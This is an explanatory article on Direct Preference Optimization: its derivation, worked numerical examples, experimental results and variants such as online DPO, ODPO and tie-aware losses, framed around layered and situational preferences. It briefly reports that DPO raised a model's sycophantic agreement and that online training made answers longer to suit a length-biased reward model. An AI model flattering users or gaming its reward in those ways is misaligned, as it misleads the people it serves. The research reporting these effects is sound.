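# Direct Preference Optimization and its limits for modelling layered, situational human preferences

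## What DPO learns from, and what layered and situational preferences are

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on records of which of two answers someone preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, which developers had used until then. Lambert (2025) traces its spread in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DPO was slow to catch on for some months, until practitioners found that it works best at surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B then used it or a close variant. Reinforcement learning has since performed slightly better in several comparisons, but DPO remains common because it needs little compute and is easy to get working.

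Each comparison gives DPO a single bit of information, which is which of two answers was preferred. The preference itself usually contains more information. It can be strong or weak, it rests on reasons that may not all count equally, and it can reverse when a different person asks the same question. How much of this a model can learn depends partly on DPO's formula and partly on what the dataset's creators recorded.

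### From next words to preferred answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the logarithm of this product as a sum of logarithms, which is easier to compute. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y, and training moves probability from some answers to others. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and the same word is used for the language model in training, with the symbol π.

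A freshly pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of responding to it. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers correct this by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to make those answers more probable, counting only the answer tokens in the loss. Because SFT works by imitation, somebody has to produce a good answer first, and the data contain no examples of what to avoid. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which is the practical reason for learning from comparisons.

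Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons in a pipeline of three steps:

1. Developers train a model with SFT so that it can answer questions at all. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples here.
2. The SFT model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and annotators choose between them. Developers then train a reward model on the choices. This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, and the number estimates how good an answer is. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step.
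3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts.

In the last of these steps, developers subtract a penalty from the reward, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, π_ref, which is a fixed copy of the model, usually taken straight after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, so a policy that moves away from them can get high scores for bad text. A policy trained only to maximise reward may also end up producing just a few high-scoring answers.

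KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it by sampling answers from the policy, dividing the policy's probability for each answer by the reference model's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy often produces answers that the reference model would hardly ever produce. A setting called β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

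DPO keeps RLHF's goal, penalty and data but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with one loss function.

### How choices become scores

A choice between two answers is not yet a score, so both RLHF and DPO need an assumption that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

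P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 2 gives an 88% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101, because the probability depends only on the gap. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

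Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and the record of deployed models supports this. But the formula requires everything that makes an answer good or bad to fit into one number, which may depend only on the prompt and the answer. It also represents the strength of a preference only by how reliably one answer is chosen over the other. An 88% chance might describe one annotator who wavers, or a crowd in which most people are sure of one answer and a minority is just as sure of the other.

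### One preference pair and what it omits

Suppose a person asks an assistant, "What does my blood test result mean?" A short technical answer suits a clinician, while a plain answer with next steps suits a patient. For both, accuracy comes before style, because a wrong answer is worse than a right one even if its wording fits the reader better.

An annotator who pictured a patient might have produced the following record. The texts are invented for illustration. Ferritin is a protein that stores iron.

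| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| prompt | What does my blood test result mean? Ferritin 9 µg/L, haemoglobin normal. |
| chosen | Your iron stores are low, but you are not anaemic. Ask your doctor what might be causing this and whether you should take iron. |
| rejected | Depleted iron stores without anaemia. Investigate for blood loss or malabsorption. |

These three fields are the whole preference pair. In papers, they are written as x, y_w (the winning answer) and y_l (the losing answer). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". That record omits almost nothing important, because nearly anyone would make the same choice for the same reason. The blood-test record, however, omits important information: the strength of the preference, the reasons for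 it, the annotator's identity, the situation, the other answers that might have been available, and the date.

Developers have collected some of this information and then discarded it. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, with no midpoint for ties. The developers reduced the eight points to two before training the reward model. Builders of datasets in the style of UltraFeedback, a popular public collection, have a model rate several answers to each prompt. They then pair the best answer with a randomly chosen worse one and discard the ratings and the other answers. "Chosen" also means only "better than the alternative shown", so both answers to the blood-test question could be medically wrong and the record would have the same form.

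Reasons are harder to recover, since many annotators never state them. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that an answer may win because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or merely shorter, and that the comparison signal is the same in each case. A model trained on the blood-test pair could learn to give next steps, but it could equally learn to write longer answers or to say "your doctor" a lot. This pair alone cannot rule out the wrong lessons, though other pairs in the dataset may.

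The companies behind the most popular models mostly hire professional workers to annotate, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values. In most of the popular DPO datasets today, a strong language model picks the preferred answer instead of a human. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, every chosen answer came from a large Qwen 3 model and every rejected answer from a tiny one, so which model wrote an answer determines its label.

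When dataset builders leave the situation out of preference data, they do so more out of habit than because of the format. In the version that PyTorch documents for its torchtune library, the two conversations in a pair share an identical prompt, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and earlier turns. A dataset builder could therefore add "the user is a haematologist". If nobody describes the user, the annotator has to imagine one. What the annotator imagined becomes part of the hidden context, which is anything that affected the choice but is absent from the data, including the annotator's identity.

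Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of further data can undo these losses. Cheng describes human preference as a set of interdependent criteria, where the right setting of each depends on all the others, and argues that every annotation reduces them to one binary signal. This is a position paper without new experiments, and the claim is stronger than the evidence here supports. With eight-point scales and system prompts, people can record at least part of what a bare pair leaves out. Cheng's argument is more convincing on the narrower point that more pairs of the same kind will not supply a field that none of them has.

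### Layered and situational preferences

The omissions fall mostly into two groups, and the distinction matters because the repairs are different.

A layered preference has internal structure. It may have degrees of strength, rank more than two answers, or rest on criteria that differ in priority. The blood-test example is layered because accuracy outranks style. One person can hold a layered preference in a single situation.

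A situational preference changes with who is asking, why, when and in what circumstances. The blood-test example is also situational, because the better of the two styles depends on whether the asker is a clinician or a patient. Seeing this kind of preference requires comparing at least two situations.

A preference can be layered or situational without being both. For example, someone who always puts accuracy before style has a layered preference that stays the same in every situation. Wanting temperatures in Celsius at home and in Fahrenheit when visiting the United States is a situational preference with no significant layers.

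To capture layered preferences, a dataset needs more than the labels "chosen" and "rejected", perhaps a grade or a separate verdict on each criterion, and the loss has to use that information. To capture situational preferences, the score r(x, y) would have to become r(x, s, y), where s stands for the circumstances. Without s, records from a clinician and a patient with opposite preferences contain the same prompt with the answers in opposite order. No single set of scores can put each answer above the other, so the Bradley-Terry model can only represent the reversal as chance. Cheng describes this conflict between comparisons from different contexts. Adding s to the prompt would resolve it, but would still not show whether a gain in style may ever make up for a loss of accuracy.

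Zhou and colleagues reach a similar division by asking when a single score is good enough. They require the objectives to be measurable, comparable on one scale, legitimate to trade against one another, and stable across contexts. Layered preferences may not meet the second and third conditions, and situational preferences fail the fourth. Zhou and colleagues also note that the same question can be a harmless request for information in one setting and a request for medical advice in another, and that some constraints apply only in certain settings. A preference can therefore be both layered and situational, since the order of priority may itself change with the situation. The blood-test example is designed to keep the two kinds separate, with a fixed priority for accuracy and a style that varies.

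### Two senses of "static"

Critics often call DPO static, and the word covers two separate complaints.

Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset of comparisons, complete before training begins. RLHF also trains its reward model on such a dataset, but the policy then keeps generating new answers, which are scored. In ordinary DPO, the policy generates no answers during training and learns only from those already in the dataset, many of which may come from other models. If the policy develops a flaw partway through training, that flaw will not appear in the dataset for anyone to mark down. Lambert describes online variants of DPO that address this by sampling new answers from the current policy and labelling them during training.

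The other complaint is that the Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences are fixed. It gives each answer one score that does not change over time, and it treats every record as a draw from the same source. Lambert observes that human preferences drift with experience, and that labelling many examples in a row can shift an annotator's taste, although the usual method treats the examples as independent.

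An online variant of DPO keeps generating new answers, but if its labels come from a reward model trained last year, those answers are still judged by last year's preferences. Fresh human labels help more, and developers collect them in rounds; Meta's team gathered preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. But if developers pool the rounds without dates, a change of mind between the third round and the tenth looks the same as a disagreement between two annotators.

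## How the DPO loss is derived and what it does

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the known formula for the best policy under any given reward. Solving that formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy, so preference pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model. Each step of the derivation adds an assumption, and several of these assumptions cause problems when preferences are layered or situational.

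### The best policy for a given reward

Written as a formula, the goal that DPO shares with RLHF is to find, for each prompt x, the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Like the Bradley-Terry model, this assumes that one score, based only on the prompt and the answer, captures what people want.

The KL divergence is itself an average, over the policy's answers, of log(π / π_ref), so both terms fit into a single average. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

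log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β

The next step is to define a new distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum, over all possible answers y, of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

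So the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to the blood-test question, the technical one with probability 80% and the plain one with probability 20%, and the plain answer's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of the plain answer grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.5 and the probability rises to 27%.

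This step assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a real network can only approximate. It also assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally do, but some good answers may start out so unlikely that training hardly ever reaches them.

### From the policy back to the reward

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling answers and improving the policy bit by bit. DPO avoids it by taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward:

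r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β · log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β · log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The derivation assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and that the reward behind their choices is the one the policy should maximise. Z(x) cancels because, in that model, choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If choices also depended on how good the answers were in absolute terms, Z(x) would remain in the formula.

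What is left is ordinary statistics. Put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, and adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

L_DPO = −(average over preference pairs of log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ))

This is the loss of a simple two-way classifier. For each pair, the computer needs only four log-probabilities (two answers, each under two models).

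In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers in every pair. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, with answers from models they may not have. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so that the data are closer to what it would generate.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but they can behave differently during training. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that DPO overfits more easily because it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, whereas RLHF subtracts the penalty throughout training. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the constraint can fail altogether, a problem IPO was designed to fix.

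### What one update does

The scaled log-ratio inside the loss is the implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Each recorded choice therefore has a predicted probability of 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, a gap of 0.2. Since σ(0.2) = 0.55, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 55%, and the loss is −log 0.55 = 0.60.

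The gradient determines what happens next:

∇L = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Training moves against this gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of it is a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, which is σ(−0.2) = 0.45 in this example. The weight is above one half for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and falls close to zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so those pairs have almost no effect.

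| Difference in log-ratios | Gap at β = 0.1 | Probability of recorded choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A log-ratio difference as large as 20 can come from small changes in token probabilities, because it is a sum over all the tokens of both answers. If each answer has 200 tokens, changing each token's probability by about 5% is enough.

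The weight matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the log-probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the resulting summarisation model produced long strings of the word "when". Without a weight that fades out, training keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already very unlikely.

The weight on each pair depends on how well the model already separates the two answers, not on how much the annotator cared about the difference. This matters for layered preferences because a pair that differs slightly in tone gets the same weight as a pair in which one answer is dangerous whenever the model's gap is the same. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +1 and −1, so preferred answers can become less likely during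 training, which is one of the problems that CPO and SimPO address.

### Why DPO never learns an absolute level

Adding 5 points to the reward of every possible answer to the blood-test question doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, since the 5 cancels in every difference. It doesn't change the best policy either, because the extra factor exp(5/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x), and cancels. In general, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), give the same choice probabilities and lead to the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues call such rewards equivalent.

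They also prove that, for a given reference model and β, every family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β · log(π / π_ref). The proof assumes that β > 0 and that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. DPO's formula can therefore express any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. This does not guarantee that training on a finite dataset will find the right policy. But it does show that criticisms of the single score, such as that it ignores situations the data doesn't record, apply equally to standard RLHF.

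The theorem also implies that no amount of pairwise data can teach DPO how good an answer is, only how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. Implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts either. A value of 0.3 for a medical answer and 0.1 for a poem does not mean that the medical answer is better. A rule like "never misread the result" sets a minimum standard, so a dataset of pairs can convey it only indirectly, by placing many acceptable answers next to unacceptable ones.

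### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

The first task was to continue film reviews positively from their first 2 to 8 tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They used GPT-2 Large to write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs from each set of four. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. This is the cleanest of the three results, but it is also the furthest from real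 human preferences because a single known number determined every choice.

For summarisation, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

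People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. Which method GPT-4 favored depended on the criterion in its instructions. It preferred DPO's summary 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned conciseness, but 47% of the time when it was judging only which summary covered the important points better.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred answers in GPT-4's evaluations. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak on this task because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model and used the best-of-128 method as a stand-in.

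One published example gives reason for caution about GPT-4 as a judge. A user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model's answer wrongly described African Americans as the country's dominant ethnic group at the time, and kept repeating offers of help until it hit the length limit. The dataset's preferred answer asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's answer because it was more detailed.

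These experiments established that a simple classification loss could compete with PPO on small models.

### Where developers use DPO now

In recent model reports, DPO is usually a short stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists all three as the key methods of post-training (everything after pretraining). But many developers skip DPO. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual recipe for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as SFT followed directly by reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence comes from models with published recipes, and it may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

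*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a particularly detailed account of using DPO to improve a model's abilities. Builders of reasoning models had mostly left preference training out because they saw it as a way to match human tastes. The Olmo team found that their model got worse when they trained it further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, but improved when they used DPO with the same kind of answers paired with much worse ones from a tiny model. The DPO stage used 200,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning also achieved more when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

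The scores of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show what each stage changed:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

DPO improved chat and programming the most, but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised instruction following above its level before DPO, but reversed part of the gain in chat. No stage improved everything, as one would expect if each stage rewards a different mix of criteria.

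Other teams have reused Olmo 3's preference data, including Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) in *Limite 1B*. Their small mathematics model has a DPO stage of 140 updates, on 128 pairs each, between distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. They set β to 5, but their loss averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it. For two 1,000-token answers, this corresponds to a β of 0.005 on the usual scale, which is less strict than the original 0.1.

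The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run on 150,000 such pairs that converged normally but made the model less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts, because they had tuned these for much higher learning rates. During DPO, the top expert changed for 54% of tokens with the mechanisms on, compared with 5% with them off. With them off, DPO improved the answers without damaging the model's reasoning.

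When DPO trains on pairs of answers from a strong model and a weak one, it can also pick up unwanted differences between the two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that serves to please the user, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to a lower rate than training only on strong-weak pairs. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), researchers rebuilt a preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter model with answers from one stronger and one weaker Qwen 3 model, and the new pairs underperformed. Using answers from a wider range of models makes it harder for the policy to rely on superficial differences alone.

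*Sequent-Prover* (2026) applies DPO to a narrower task, comparing SFT and DPO versions of models that write machine-checkable logical arguments. At 4 billion parameters, 7,213 problems were solved at least once by both versions, 25 only by the DPO version, and 8 only by the SFT version. The DPO version's main advantage was succeeding more reliably over repeated attempts. This fits the derivation, in which DPO shifts probability among answers that the reference model can already produce.

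### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Olmo 3, Instella-MoE and Limite learned from answers that other models had written in advance. The alternative is on-policy data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it.

Raheja and Pochhi draw on work by Song and colleagues to give a theoretical reason to expect fresh answers to help. An offline method such as DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its dataset covers the answers of every policy that training might produce, while for an online method, covering the best policy's answers is enough. DPO gets no signal about a good answer that is missing from its fixed dataset, but a model that samples its own answers may generate it.

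Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much it matters that training answers come from a recent copy of the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers and varied how often they updated the copy that generated them. They never updated it in the offline version, updated it after every training step in the online version, and updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the semi-online versions. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a correct and an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored several answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. They also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group.

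| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

With fresh answers, DPO did about as well as GRPO. This suggests that much of DPO's reputation for lagging behind reinforcement learning comes from training on fixed data, and little from the loss itself. The offline run also used the starting model's own answers, so the gap between it and the run with fresh answers shows only how much performance fell because those answers went out of date. The experiment does not show how pairs from other models, like those for Olmo 3, would have compared.

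Online training made the policy better at whatever the judge rewarded, even when the judge was flawed, and performance on criteria the judge did not score could get worse. The reward model for chat gave higher scores to long answers, and the policy's answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. Online training on chat alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both tasks together, the model reached 57.3% on Math500 and still did well on chat.

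The main argument for fixed data is cost, because online training requires someone or something to judge every new answer during training. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that online methods often do better but argues that offline ones are still worth studying. The case for offline methods is strongest where each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that carries out long research tasks. Its developers sampled several attempts per task, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. A common compromise, also used in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, is to generate one batch of the model's own answers before training and mix it with existing pairs.

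Some developers now use online DPO despite the extra computation. For *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of small models from the French company Mistral, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt and a reward model compares them. Mistral's team found that this matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. An answer stuck in an endless loop automatically loses, which let the team address a flaw that appears only in the model's own output. The reasoning versions go through online DPO last, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversational style. (The report abbreviates online DPO as ODPO, which elsewhere stands for DPO with an Offset.) The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage, after which 3.8% of answers still ran on without end, fewer than at earlier checkpoints.

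Both teams also replaced the hard label with a probability. If the reward model gives one answer a 55% chance of being better, the loss counts that answer as the winner with weight 0.55 and as the loser with weight 0.45. Training on that pair then settles at an implicit reward gap of 0.2, the same as in the worked example, whereas training on a hard label would keep widening the gap. This restores some of the gradation that a bare pair lacks, although the gradation reflects the reward model's confidence.

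## How strongly one answer is preferred: offsets, ties and rankings (ODPO)

DPO gives two pairs the same weight if the model separates the answers equally well in both, even if one rejected answer merely misspells "haemoglobin" and the other recommends ten times the safe dose of iron.

How strongly one answer is preferred matters whenever a model cannot improve everywhere at once. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, considers the choice between fixing a factual error on one prompt and improving the style on another. Each improvement wins its own comparison, but the labels don't show which is worth more. Whitfill proves that no algorithm relying only on such comparisons can reliably find the model people prefer most.

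### Strength as a frequency

A defender of DPO can reply that the Bradley-Terry model does represent strength of preference, as how often an answer wins. The ideal DPO policy has an implicit reward gap equal to the log-odds of the true preference rate. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation in its analysis. If 95 of 100 annotators choose the same answer, the gap should be log(95/5), or about 2.9, and if only 55 choose it, the gap should be about 0.2.

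Recovering these rates requires repeated labels for each pair. With only one label, the winner has won 100% of its comparisons, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap widens on every pair, however strongly or weakly the annotator preferred the winner. Similar pairs can partly replace repeated labels, because a network generalises across them, but there may not be enough similar pairs.

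Even perfect frequencies would measure how many annotators prefer an answer, which is not quite the same as how strongly they prefer it. A hundred annotators might all prefer the correct spelling while none considers it important. Frequencies also become uninformative when the difference is large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that leads by 10 points loses about one comparison in 22,000, so telling a lead of 10 from a lead of 12 would take an enormous number of labels.

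### Adding an offset to the loss

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the missing information to the loss directly. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset Δ from the implicit reward gap:

L_ODPO = −(average over preference pairs of log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) − Δ ))

The derivation of ODPO's loss treats each implicit reward as a noisy measurement, adding an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution, which is used to model the largest of many random values. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that the preferred answer has the higher noisy reward is σ(gap), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than Δ is σ(gap − Δ), which ODPO maximises. In effect, the offset changes the meaning of a label from "better" to "better by at least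 Δ".

The offset comes from scores for the two answers:

Δ = α · f(score(x, y_w) − score(x, y_l))

Here f is any increasing function, and α sets how much the scores count. With α = 0, ODPO is ordinary DPO.

Take two pairs with score gaps of 1 and 4, a logarithmic f and α = 1. The offsets are log 1 = 0 and log 4 ≈ 1.39. The gradient weight is now σ(Δ − gap), so the pair with the larger score gap starts with more weight and keeps it for longer:

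| Implicit reward gap | Weight at score gap 1 | Weight at score gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Because the offset uses the logarithm of the score gap, a gap below 1 gives a negative offset. A pair with a gap of 0.25 starts with a weight of only 0.2, and the loss penalises a model only lightly for ranking it slightly wrongly. The offsets also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 adds 2.3 to every offset, although nobody's preferences have changed.

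A fixed margin avoids this dependence on scores, but it doesn't reflect how strongly one answer is preferred. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO as a single loss with a target margin, which in SimPO is the same for every pair.

### What ODPO gained in experiments

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first two, they used classifier scores to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) to avoid toxic text, varying β in both tasks. They then looked for the runs with the best trade-offs, those that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model.

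| Task | Training pairs | Best trade-offs achieved by ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive reviews | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive reviews | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 10,000 | 57% |

On the two smaller toxicity datasets, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did almost as well as ODPO. This suggests that knowing the strength of each preference helps most when there are few pairs.

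The sentiment scores also suggest that ODPO may have helped as much by reducing the influence of near-ties as by requiring wide gaps where the difference was large. Scores ran from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones, so a logarithmic offset was between 0 and 0.69 for a pair of opposite reviews and negative for a pair of similar ones. When the researchers used the raw score gap instead of its logarithm, the model had to move more than twice as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence, to reach the same reward.

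Only the third task, summarising Reddit posts, used human scores, which were on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 test posts, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 posts, chance alone can easily move a result by 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split. This makes the evidence for ODPO weaker on this task than on the tasks without human scores.

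### Ties

Pairs in which neither answer is better are at the weak end of the scale, and developers usually throw them away. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers trained with DPO only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better".

Chen and colleagues instead replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two models that give ties a separate probability. In the Rao-Kupper model (1967), a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold α and calls those pairs ties. The chance of a clear win is σ(gap − α), the same expression as in ODPO with a fixed offset. In the Davidson model (1970), the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning. With either model, training on a pair marked as a win raises the implicit reward gap, while training on a tie moves it towards zero. The researchers set the parameters so that two equally good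 answers tie half the time.

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO, which can train on ties, were tested on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data as if they were clear wins reduced performance, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions performed about as well with ties as DPO did without them, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

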